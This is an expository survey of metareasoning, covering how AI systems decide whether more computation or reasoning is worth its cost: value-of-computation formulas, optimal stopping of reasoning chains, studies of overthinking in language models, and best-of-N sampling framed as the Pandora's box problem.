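Good choices about computing also require discrimination. Suppose the questions on which a system says 60% are an equal mix of two kinds, with A right 98% of the time on one kind and 22% on the other. The system is calibrated, and if each check lowers its score by 0.05, it will check every question and average 0.65. A system that could tell the two kinds apart would answer the first kind immediately and check only the second, averaging about 0.80 with half as many checks.

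The system also needs an accurate estimate of how reliable the check is. A check that tends to make the same mistakes as the system might return A whether or not A is correct. If the system still treated the check as 90% reliable, it would raise its confidence in A from 60% to 93% and answer, with a calculated expected score of 0.79 when the true expected score was −0.2.

### Several computations in a row

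A system can usually run more than one computation, and the result of the first may affect whether a second is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues describe this situation as a metalevel decision process. Its state is the list of results so far. At each point the system either pays c to run another computation, which adds a result to the list, or stops and takes the action that now looks best. A policy is a rule for making this choice in every state. If N is the number of computations the system ends up running, then

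value of a policy = expected (utility of the final action − c × N)

They prove an upper bound on how much computing the best policy does on average:

expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information ÷ c

The value of perfect information is how much the system would gain, on average, from being told the truth without having to compute it. No series of computations can be worth more than that, and under the best policy, the expected deductions for computing never exceed the expected gain. In the example with answers A and B, perfect information would raise the system's expected earnings from 0 to 1. If each check takes 0.05 off its earnings, the best policy therefore runs at most 20 checks on average.

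The actual number is much lower. If the errors of different checks are independent, the best policy is to keep checking until one answer has come up two more times than the other. This takes 2.4 checks on average and scores 0.84 after the penalty for checking, compared with 0.65 for a single check.

The best policy is difficult to work out when there are many possible computations, so most programs look only one step ahead. This approach, called the myopic policy, compares stopping now with running one more computation and then stopping. Given correct probabilities, it never runs a computation when the best policy would stop, because it does so only if running one computation and then stopping has a higher expected value than stopping now.

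But the myopic policy often stops too early. Suppose the first check returns A, which raises the probability of A to 93% and makes answering worth 0.79. If the system had to stop after one more check, that check would add only 0.03, less than its cost of 0.05, so the myopic policy stops. If the second check returned B, the system would be back at 60%. The 0.03 is calculated as if the system would then give no answer and earn nothing, but it could check again, which makes continuing worth 0.90. The myopic policy earns 0.77 overall, compared with 0.84 for the best policy.

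Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the one-step assumption "untenable in general" but still used it in a program that played Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

If the myopic policy would stop now and in every state that further computing could lead to, then stopping now is optimal. Hay and colleagues use this to study a choice between two actions, one with a known chance of success and the other with an unknown chance that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The system can simulate the second action, and each simulation lowers the system's utility by c. Each simulation also shifts the estimate less than the one before, and the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 of them. When c is 0.001, the limit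 is 247.

Other problems have no such limit. In another of the paper's examples, one action succeeds half of the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the best policy keeps simulating the second action until its successes and failures differ by two. After two simulations, there is a 4/9 chance that the system has seen one success and one failure, which leaves it with the same beliefs it had at the start. (The paper gives this chance as 1/3, apparently by mistake.) This can happen any number of times, so there is no upper limit on how long the best policy may run, although it eventually stops with probability 1.

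The system with the 90% check is in the same position. Two checks disagree 18% of the time, which returns its confidence to 60%. In about one case in 28 million, it will run 20 checks and still be at 60%. By then it has spent 1.00, everything a right answer could earn, but the best policy is still to run another check, because the money can't be recovered and the choice is the same as at the start.

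Choosing what to simulate resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Programs that play Go have used bandit algorithms to choose which moves to simulate. But a gambler wins or loses money on every pull, which is a reason to avoid machines that seem bad. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and only the move finally played affects the game. Hay and colleagues point out that bandit algorithms therefore too rarely simulate options that currently look poor. The algorithms also have no rule for stopping, because their designers assumed that the gambler would play forever.

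Choosing computations also differs from a standard type of bandit problem, in which the gambler can give each machine a priority score without considering the others. Hay and colleagues show that this doesn't work for computations, because which one should come first can depend on the other actions available. Suppose action 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and action 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. The system can compute the value of either action, and each computation subtracts 0.2 from the final value. If a third action is known to be worth 0, the system should examine action 1 first. If the third action is known to be worth 1, it should examine action 2 first, even though nothing about actions 1 and 2 has changed.

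In a test of this approach, a modified Go program chose among possible next moves by estimating the value of each simulation, and kept the bandit method for positions further ahead. On a small board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the original program.

### Deciding how long to think takes thought

Calculating the value of a computation also takes computation. The system would have to decide whether that calculation was worth doing, then whether making that decision was worth the effort, and so on. Horvitz called this an "infinite analytical regress" in 1987 and wrote that designers would have to cut it off with limits found by experience or rules of thumb.

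*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) shows that deciding optimally at each moment whether to plan or act takes an agent appreciably more computation than solving the original planning problem. Just setting up the decision may require running the planner until it finishes, when the agent no longer needs to decide whether to keep planning.

*Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (Godara, Aléman and Yu, 2024) studies repeated choices between options with unknown rewards. It proves that an optimal policy plans further only if the planning ends up changing its next action. An ideal policy can foresee this because, in the model, the effect of each planning step already follows from the agent's present state. A real system would usually have to do the planning to find out whether it changed anything, which makes the ideal policy hard to match.

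These results count against trying to make optimal decisions about thinking, but a system can still benefit from fairly good decisions that take little computation. Lin and colleagues tried one-step look-ahead on agents crossing a large grid in strong winds. Their method assumed that the next round of planning would improve the agent's estimates by no more than the previous round had. It did well when planning could help a lot. When they made it look further ahead, its errors accumulated and it performed poorly.

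It did less well on a map where the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it was thinking. The agent sometimes kept thinking for too long and got stuck. One-step look-ahead can't cause this when the system knows the value of each computation, but here the system had only rough estimates.

A system can also learn in advance when to compute, so that each decision takes little time. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) use the fact that the value of a computation, before any penalty for computing, lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. Their method takes a weighted average of such quantities, subtracts an estimate of future penalties, and learns the weights by trial and error. On problems with two to five options, it achieved 99.1% of the best possible score, compared with about 91% for one-step look-ahead and about 30%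 for always computing as much as possible.

Callaway and colleagues also tested whether the method's benefit outweighed the time it spent choosing computations. In a hypothetical emergency, a tornado is approaching up to 30 cities, and an official has 24 hours to decide which to evacuate. Simulating the effect on one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy took about three milliseconds to choose which city to simulate next. To be conservative, they counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, more than a thousand times as long, and the policy still led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities. The advantage would shrink if running a simulation took hardly any longer than choosing one.

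Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, avoid the regress with a formula that takes a fixed, short time to evaluate. Suppose the quality of an answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), where k measures how fast the program improves it, and each second of delay costs c. The program should stop when the next second would improve the answer by less than it costs:

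best stopping time = ln(k/c) ÷ k

If k is 0.1 and c is 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds. If the delay penalty c doubles to 0.08, it should run for 2.23 seconds, and if c is 0.1 or more, it shouldn't start. In the paper's example, evaluating the formula takes a hundredth of a second, however hard the problem is.

They also consider a program that can spend time planning before it starts solving a problem. If the goal is to reach a certain quality as soon as possible, the program should keep planning as long as each extra second saves more than a second of execution. Suppose the program with k = 0.1 must produce an answer of quality 0.95. Without planning, this takes 30 seconds. If each second of planning raises k by 0.03, the program should plan for 6.7 seconds, which cuts execution to 10 seconds, for a total of 16.7 seconds.

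Neither approach removes the regress, because someone still has to measure how fast the program improves its answers or train the policy that decides when to stop. But they can do this once, before the system is under time pressure, and use the result on thousands of problems. If the new problems are unlike the old ones, the measurements and the policy may be wrong for them.

Language models can also reason in words about what to do next. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) made this an explicit step for agents and tested it with three frontier models on four benchmarks. At the main computing budgets, agents that reasoned about how to use their budget did better than agents without this step in every matched comparison. They also kept improving with larger budgets, while the others often levelled off.

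A model can lose value by judging too quickly whether to continue. In one experiment in *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 had to decide whether to accept a simulated laboratory sample, reject it or do more work on it. No time remained for more work, but the model had to infer this from the schedule. On a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1 and accepting a bad one loses 1, the model scored an average of 0.268 below the best decision when it answered without reasoning. About 70% of that shortfall came from asking to continue when it should have accepted. When the model could reason first, the total shortfall fell to 0.057.

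### When costs and utilities are unknown

The formula also requires estimates of the harm from a wrong answer and the harm from a minute of delay, in the same units. People seldom know either. Horvitz dealt with this by asking doctors in advance how quickly the value of a treatment recommendation declined in different kinds of emergency, so the program already had an estimate of the harm from delay when a patient arrived. This is practical in a hospital unit that sees the same emergencies repeatedly, but a general-purpose chatbot has little information about what is at stake for each user.

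When the time available is fixed, nobody needs to assign it a value. The official with 24 hours before the tornado only has to use them well, so Callaway and colleagues could rank the possible simulations without converting hours into lives or money. Hay and colleagues set the value of time by experiment, running their Go program with different assumed penalties per simulation. A penalty of one millionth of a win gave the best results. That approach requires a clear measure of success and enough trials to compare the settings.

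A rough idea of the stakes is often enough to decide whether to run a computation. In the example with answers A and B, suppose running the check lowers the payoff by 0.05. The check is worth running whether the penalty for a wrong answer is zero or 12 times the reward for a right one. Someone very unsure of the penalty can therefore still decide with confidence, but overstating the chance of A as 98% instead of 60% reverses the decision. How long to compute can be more sensitive to the stakes. Doubling the penalty for delay cut Horvitz and Breese's stopping time by three quarters.

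The benefit of thinking and the harm from delay may also be related. Barazandeh and colleagues set deadlines for Claude Haiku 5.5 to accept or reject laboratory samples, and the system automatically rejected a sample if the answer arrived late. A developer might estimate the value of reasoning by multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average improvement over automatic rejection. If half of the answers are on time and the average improvement is 0.2, the estimate is 0.1. But the model may take longest on the cases where its answer would help most. If on-time answers are worth 0.05 and late ones would have been worth 0.35, the average is still 0.2, but the system gains only 0.025.

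They found this pattern in 1,200 decisions with a 2.1-second deadline. Late answers would have been worth about five times as much as on-time ones, and the simple estimate was about twice the actual value of reasoning. They did not detect a deadline effect for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already made good decisions without reasoning. Developers can avoid the error by recording each answer's value and arrival time together, and scoring the action the system actually takes.

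## Whether to stop reasoning or continue

A developer can interrupt a reasoning model after any paragraph of its chain of thought and make it answer. Whether to do so depends on two probabilities, both judged at that point. The stop-now probability is the chance that the model's answer would be correct if it were interrupted then. The final-answer probability is the chance that its answer will be correct if it is left to finish. Zhou and colleagues call these the commitment and the verdict.

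A developer can find out what a model would answer now by copying its unfinished chain of reasoning, ending the reasoning there, and asking for an answer. The developer can also let many copies run to the end to estimate how often the model would finish with the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues describe two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. In one, the current answer has a 75% chance of being right, so stopping raises the chance of a correct answer by 25 points. In the other, the current answer has a 25% chance of being right, so stopping lowers it by 25 points. Somebody who knew only the 50% figure couldn't tell which chain to stop.

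Many predictors estimate only the probability that the final answer will be correct. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured a model's uncertainty at every token of a reasoning chain. They summarized the uncertainty curve in 30 numbers, such as its slope and its average level early in the chain, and trained simple classifiers on them to predict whether the final answer would be correct. On grade-school word problems, the AUROC was as high as 0.807, and it reached 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. The language models were small (0.5 to 8 billion parameters). A developer could use such a forecast to abandon a bad chain and start again, but it doesn't show whether the answer available after 300 tokens is better or worse than the final answer.

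### Why a forecast of the final answer is not enough

Watching the final-answer probability change over time doesn't help either, because an exact forecast of the final answer is a martingale. Every complete chain passes through some next paragraph, so the present probability is the average of the possible next ones:

final-answer probability now = Σ (chance of each next paragraph) × (final-answer probability after it)

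This is true after every paragraph, whatever answer the model currently holds. Suppose a model has found the correct answer but has a 50% chance of later replacing it with a wrong one. An exact forecast of whether the final answer will be correct is already at 50%, because it accounts for the possible replacement, and it has no tendency to fall as the chain continues. The forecast would also be 50% for a model that had a wrong answer and a 50% chance of correcting it.

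The stop-now probability can have a trend. It is about a different answer each time, namely the one the model would give at that point, so a predictable rise or fall isn't a sign of poor calibration. When the chain ends, the current answer is the final answer, and both probabilities become 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Therefore

expected stop-now probability at the end = final-answer probability now

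and, subtracting the present stop-now probability from both sides,

expected change in the stop-now probability = final-answer probability − stop-now probability

For the chain with a 75% chance of being right now and a 50% chance of ending right, the expected change is −25 points. Stopping avoids this loss:

accuracy gained by stopping = stop-now probability − final-answer probability

Further reasoning also costs time and money. With a price on each token, the value of computation becomes

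value of continuing = final-answer probability − stop-now probability − (price per token × expected remaining tokens)

The chain whose current answer has a 25% chance of being right might need another 5,000 tokens to finish, and finishing would raise that chance by 25 percentage points. If saving 1,000 tokens is worth two points of accuracy, those 5,000 tokens are worth 10 points, so the system should continue. If saving 1,000 tokens is worth six points, they are worth 30, and the system should stop even though its answer would probably improve.

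### How often a model loses a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues measured the difference between the two probabilities for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Each chain of reasoning could run up to 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, they copied the chain and had the copy answer immediately while the original continued.

They then took each chain that had a correct answer at some checkpoint in its first 2,048 tokens, and generated four new continuations from the first such checkpoint. There were 379 of these starting points. They included every such chain regardless of its final answer, because using only chains that ended wrong would exaggerate the danger of continuing.

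Stopping would have given the right answer at all 379 points. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended with a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points. In another run, with eight chains for each of 367 problems, the ten worst problems accounted for 40% of the chains that found a correct answer early and then lost it. A rule to prevent these losses would have to detect a small number of unusual problems.

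A developer couldn't gain 3.6 points simply by stopping chains early. Zhou and colleagues chose where to stop using their knowledge that the current answer was right, which a deployed system doesn't have. If the system stopped chains whose current answers were wrong, it would lose any corrections that might have come later.

They also tried to make the model abandon correct answers. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that it had made an error and that a wrong answer was correct. When they interrupted the model immediately after this sentence, it gave the right answer only 32.2% of the time and the planted one 64.4% of the time. When they let it continue, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the false hint (94.4%).

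The hint lowered the stop-now probability from 100% to about 32%, while the final-answer probability hardly changed. The right decision was to keep reasoning, since a system that interrupted the model at that moment would usually have received the planted answer.

### Why accuracy falls among long chains

Charts of accuracy against reasoning length often show a decline at long lengths. Many of them average only over the chains still running at each length, so accuracy can fall without any answer changing. Suppose four chains are running and three currently have the right answer, for an accuracy of 75%. If two of the correct chains finish, one of the remaining two is correct, and accuracy among unfinished chains falls to 50%.

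Statisticians call this a survivorship effect. Chains for easy problems tend to finish early with correct answers, which leaves the hard problems behind. Zhou and colleagues separate the two possible causes of a decline:

change in accuracy among unfinished chains = change in the answers of chains that keep running + change in which chains remain

They measure the change in the answers by comparing the same chains at the beginning and end of each 512-token interval. The table shows some of their results in percentage points, summed over the intervals from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens except in the last row.

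| Model | Total change | From changed answers | From chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

The chains that were still running improved their answers on average, even where the chart showed a decline. The same pattern appeared in all six models tested and on a second, harder benchmark. The evidence is weaker for very long chains. In the run of up to 16,384 tokens, the confidence interval for the change in answers went from −4.4 to +21.8, so the true effect could be slightly harmful.

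A simulated rule that uses the correct answer to stop each chain at its best checkpoint shows the most that early stopping could gain. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 77.5% to 80.0%, using 39% fewer tokens in both cases.

No practical stopping rule can do better than one that knows the answers. None of the 44 practical configurations tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. One rule based on agreement between successive answers used 42% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell to 65.5%.

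These simulations used only 110 chains from the smaller model and 80 from the larger one, so the gains of about two points are rough estimates. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and all the problems were mathematical. Much larger models may lose correct answers more or less often. For the models in these experiments, the main benefit of stopping early is that it saves tokens.

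### Stopping as a decision at every paragraph

Comparing an immediate answer with the final one leaves out the option of reasoning a little longer and then stopping. Suppose the current answer has a 50% chance of being right, and another 500 tokens would raise this to 80%. The model would then spend 4,500 more tokens checking its work without changing the answer. If we score each option by its percentage chance of being right, minus one point per 100 additional tokens, stopping now (50) is better than finishing (30), but stopping after 500 tokens (75) is best.

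Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, treat the whole chain as an optimal stopping problem. The reward for stopping after L tokens is the accuracy of the answer minus λL, where λ is the price per token. If λ is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than one percentage point. The best achievable value from any point, V, satisfies what is known as a Bellman equation:

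V(now) = the larger of
(a) the stop-now probability
(b) expected V(after the next paragraph) − λ × tokens in the next paragraph

V leaves out the tokens the model has already used. The system should stop when (a) is at least as large as (b). The expected value in (b) allows for stopping at any later paragraph, so it covers the option of reasoning for just 500 more tokens.

A common alternative is to stop when the stop-now probability passes a fixed threshold, such as 90%. Ehab and colleagues prove that this rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best one, even if the system knows the stop-now probability exactly and uses the best threshold.

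Their proof uses two equally common kinds of unfinished chain. Suppose that in both, an answer given now has a 1% chance of being right, and that every 1,000 tokens cost 0.1. A promising chain will reach the right answer after 1,000 more tokens, for a reward of 0.9. A hopeless one will run for another 9,000 tokens and end with a wrong answer, for a reward of −0.9. The average rewards are:

stop both kinds: 0.01
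continue both kinds: (0.9 − 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0
continue only the promising chains: (0.9 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.455

A threshold can't separate the two kinds because both have a 1% chance of being correct now. Its reward is at most 0.01, while the best rule's is about 45 times as large. If the chance of being correct now were 0.1%, the best rule's reward would be about 450 times as large, and the ratio can grow without limit. However, the difference between the two rewards in this example never exceeds half a correct answer per question. The theorem also doesn't show how common such cases are among real chains.

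The final-answer probability would tell these two kinds of chain apart immediately, because it is 100% for one and 0% for the other. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the final-answer probabilities were equal, and only the stop-now probability could tell the chains apart. A good stopping rule therefore needs information about both probabilities.

To train their stopping rule, Ehab and colleagues ran a model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. After each paragraph of reasoning, they ended the reasoning in a copy of the chain, forced an answer and checked it. This gave them the reward for stopping at every paragraph, so they could calculate the expected reward of any stopping policy without generating more text. The policy leaves the original model unchanged and adds retrained copies of its last two layers and a small output layer, which together give a probability of stopping after each paragraph.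 When the penalty per token was low from the start, training got stuck on policies that almost never stopped. They solved this by starting with a higher penalty and lowering it in stages.

On most combinations of model and benchmark, the method saved between 20% and 60% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. For a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, it cut reasoning by 59%, while accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.0%. It saved only 7% on AIME, an American exam for strong high-school students, because harder problems leave less reasoning to cut. Accuracy on AIME fell from 48.0% to 47.1%.

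Stopping early can also reduce accuracy. For one model already trained to reason concisely, the setting with the best combined score for accuracy and length cut reasoning on AIME by more than half, but accuracy fell from 44.4% to 36.9%. The 7-billion-parameter models also sometimes continued reasoning in the answer after the policy had stopped the chain. In the main experiments, the researchers prevented this by making the model write its final answer immediately. The largest model they tested had 20 billion parameters.

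### What other methods predict

Three other methods try to avoid reasoning that isn't worth the computation, but they estimate different things. *Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how the chance of a correct answer will change with further reasoning. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) trains a model to stop once its answer has stopped changing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) rewards chains of reasoning that make the correct answer more likely and penalizes their length.

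| Source | What the method estimates | What it learns from | How the chain ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehab and colleagues | Whether stopping beats continuing at a given price per token | Whether the answer is correct at each paragraph | A separate policy interrupts the model |
| Zabounidis and colleagues | The chance of a correct answer after various amounts of further reasoning | Whether answers at later points in the chain are correct | A rule compares the forecast gain with the price |
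| Brown and colleagues | Whether the current answer will stay the same | Agreement among the model's own answers | The model ends its own reasoning |
| De Sabbata and colleagues | How much a complete chain helps, minus its length | The known correct answer and the model's own probabilities | The model learns to write shorter chains |

Zabounidis and colleagues attach a small forecaster to a model's internal activations. It predicts the chance of success if the model answers after 0, 512, 1,024 or more further tokens, up to 8,192. The prediction for zero tokens is the stop-now probability, and the rest of the curve shows what additional reasoning would buy. Users can change the price per token without retraining anything. The system continues if, for some number of further tokens t,

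(chance of success after t tokens) × (1 − value of the best answer so far) > price per token × t

Suppose the best answer so far has a 60% chance of being right, and a new answer after another 2,000 tokens is forecast to have an 80% chance. The left side is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, but replacing the old answer with the new one raises accuracy by only 0.20. The formula assumes that the system can tell whether the new answer is right and return to the old one if it isn't. If the system can't check answers reliably, the rule may make it reason for too long.

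In tests on four mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model with this rule used 26% fewer tokens than the same model with a fixed cutoff, at the same accuracy. The forecaster sometimes overestimated the benefit of more reasoning, which wasted tokens.

Brown and colleagues label their training examples without needing correct answers. They record a complete chain, check what the model would have answered at many points along it, and label a point "stop" if that answer and all later ones match the final answer. In one chain, for example, the model had the correct answer of 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens. It later changed this to 106, then returned to 107 and kept it from token 1,573 onwards, so every point from there on is labelled "stop". Brown and colleagues then train the model to produce its usual end-of-reasoning marker at such points, with a penalty that keeps the rest of its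 behaviour close to the original.

The model should also stop when a wrong answer is stable, because the rest of the recorded reasoning doesn't correct it. But if a chain reaches the right answer and then settles on a wrong one, the points where it was right are labeled "continue". The method can therefore save tokens after an answer has settled, but its labels don't teach the model to stop at a correct answer that it would otherwise replace with a wrong one. Such cases are uncommon, judging from the results of Zhou and colleagues. Each label also depends on a single continuation, and another run from the same point might have gone differently.

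On MATH-500, this training cut a 4-billion-parameter model's token count by 40%, from 4,829 to 2,904, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. Limiting the original model to 4,096 tokens gave only 87.7% accuracy and used slightly more tokens on average than the trained model. At about 2,350 tokens per problem, training the model to imitate the same chains, cut off where the answer became stable, gave 87.5%, compared with 93.6% for a version of this training that stops earlier.

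They also tested whether the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker predicted which correct answers would stay correct, comparing points at the same token count. The AUROC was about 0.70 after training, while the original model was no better than chance. The trained model's marker probability therefore provides information about whether an answer will stay correct, beyond what the length of the chain and the correctness of the current answer provide.

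The benefits varied on other tasks. On olympiad problems, accuracy rose by 3.8 points with 36% fewer tokens, but on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, it fell by 3.7 points with 49% fewer. Using fewer tokens didn't always save much time. When the hardware handled 32 problems at once, total time fell by only about 7%.

De Sabbata and colleagues judge complete chains rather than looking for a stopping point. The reward for a chain is

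ln(probability of the correct answer with the chain ÷ probability without it) − cost of the chain's tokens

The researchers generated four reasoning chains for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them and repeated this for five rounds. The resulting models wrote 23% to 32% fewer tokens than models trained with a similar method that rewards only correct answers, and their average accuracy was slightly higher. They shortened their chains most on the questions they could already answer without reasoning.

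The logarithm makes this reward different from the usual value of computation. A chain that raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 4% gets the same reward as one that raises it from 20% to 80%, although it adds only 3 points of accuracy instead of 60. The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning. Their chains were about 150 to 260 tokens long, so the results may not hold for chains of many thousands of tokens.

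### Whether longer reasoning causes errors

Long chains of reasoning often end in wrong answers, but their length may not be the cause. Hard problems take more reasoning and produce more mistakes. Even on a single problem, a failing attempt may run longer because the model hasn't settled on an answer. To show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, an experiment has to change the amount of reasoning and hold everything else fixed.

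Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, collect several findings about answer length and accuracy. In 72% of the 2025 AIME problems that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, the longer answer was more likely to be wrong. On AIME and a similar competition, the shortest answers from the model QwQ-32B were 2 points more accurate than randomly chosen ones and used 31% fewer tokens.

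Comparing answers to the same problem rules out difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. If failing attempts tend to run long, choosing the shortest answer will improve accuracy even if further thinking never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. These findings are a reason to prefer short answers when several are available, but they don't show that interrupting the long attempts would have made them right.

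Huang and colleagues also looked for the first step in a chain at which the correct answer appeared. In one example, a model derived the answer within 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. More than half of the responses they studied contained such redundant steps. These steps wasted tokens, but the responses still ended correctly, so they aren't evidence that extra reasoning lowers accuracy.

Their own method keeps several partial chains at once, extends the ones the model gives the highest average probability, and discards the rest. In a test on 100 problems, a version of this search raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens, not counting the discarded chains. But the search produces different chains, so its success doesn't show that the original ones were correct before they became long.

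*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that longer reasoning can do harm. In one task, the researchers told models that somebody has an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. They gave each model the same questions with different instructions about how much to reason, from not at all to thousands of tokens.

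Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it was asked to reason for longer. When the prompt included irrelevant computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The questions were the same at every reasoning length, so their difficulty can't explain the decline. Asking the model to think longer did make it worse at these tasks, but the instructions also changed the wording of the prompt, which could explain some of the effect.

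Excerpts from the reasoning suggest that this happened because the models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them. In another task, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. As it reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Its predictions also became less accurate. Giving it some examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

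Gema and colleagues also let models choose how long to reason. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In the fruit task with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. This difference doesn't prove that longer thinking caused the errors, because confused reasoning would also run long. When the researchers set DeepSeek R1's reasoning budget instead, its accuracy showed no such decline.

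The contrast was similar on logic puzzles. When the models chose how long to reason, accuracy fell consistently as length increased. With set budgets, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again, while changes in the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 were mostly within the margin of error. The paper suggests that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose the length themselves. A simpler explanation is that failing attempts tend to run long, which makes longer attempts less accurate when attempts are ranked by length but doesn't affect the comparison between budgets.

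The harm also depended on the task and the model. The researchers designed the fruit questions to be distracting, and found no decline on several standard arithmetic benchmarks. When the distractions were pieces of code, o3 became more accurate with larger budgets. The models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is today.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed records of people and reasoning models attempting the same problems. The main data came from visual puzzles that involve working out a rule from examples and applying it to a grid. The models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.30.

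When Wang compared successes and failures on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failures, whereas the models' reasoning was about 26% longer in failed attempts than in successful ones. Some people seem to have given up early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of hesitation than their successful ones, even after adjusting for length.

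Questions about everyday physical and social situations gave a similar pattern, although the human result could be due to chance. On a third task, about relations between objects, successes took longer than failures for both groups when Wang analysed the groups separately. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so the result is uncertain.

These results don't show that thinking harmed the models' answers. The data contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the models' results can only be compared across different models on the same puzzle. A model that failed after long reasoning might also have failed with less reasoning. Continuing might even have been a reasonable gamble, if it had a fair chance of success at the time. People also have other uses for their time, so they may give up at a point where a model with no penalty for using tokens would be right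 to continue.

Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to a model's repeated attempts at the same problem, and obtaining the final answer the same way each time. This experiment could settle the question. If accuracy rises with the budget, the long failures may be part of a policy that works well on average. If accuracy levels off while the chains keep growing, the additional tokens don't help, and if it falls, the additional thinking is doing harm.

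## Dividing computing effort among attempts and questions

A system can start again and generate another complete answer instead of extending one chain of reasoning. In best-of-N sampling, a model answers the same question N times, a reward model scores the answers, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Developers usually fix N in advance, so the system keeps sampling even if the first answer is excellent, and stops after N answers even if they are all poor.

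### When to stop sampling

The economist Martin Weitzman studied this kind of choice in the 1970s as the Pandora's box problem. Each box contains an unknown reward, and the player pays a known fee to open it. The player opens boxes one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps the best reward found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each new answer from a language model as a box. The reward is the answer's score, and the fee is the computation needed to generate it.

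Another sample helps only if its score v is higher than the best score so far. The system should continue if the average improvement, counted as zero when v is lower, is greater than the cost c. The stopping level τ is the score at which the two are equal:

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A new score is above τ with probability 1 − τ, and when it is, it exceeds τ by (1 − τ)/2 on average. Therefore

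(1 − τ)² ÷ 2 = c
τ = 1 − √(2c)

If each sample takes 0.02 off the net score, τ is 0.8, and the system should stop at the first score above 0.8. One sample in five is that good, so this takes five samples on average. The accepted score averages 0.90 and the samples take off an average of 0.10, which leaves a net score of 0.80. Always taking six samples, the best fixed number, leaves an average of 0.74.

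Looking just one step ahead is optimal here, although it can make a system stop too early in other settings. The best score so far can never fall, so once another sample isn't worth the computation, no later sample will be either.

Boxes can also differ, for instance when a system can call several models. Each model then has its own stopping level, and Weitzman's rule opens the box with the highest level first. Suppose a larger model's scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, and each sample from it uses computing effort worth 0.05 on the same scale. Its average score is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the first model, but its stopping level is about 0.76, which is lower than the first model's. The system should therefore keep sampling the first model. Hay and colleagues showed that priority scores of this kind don't always work for computations in general, but in their examples the system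 could take an action without examining it, whereas here it can't submit an answer that no model has generated.

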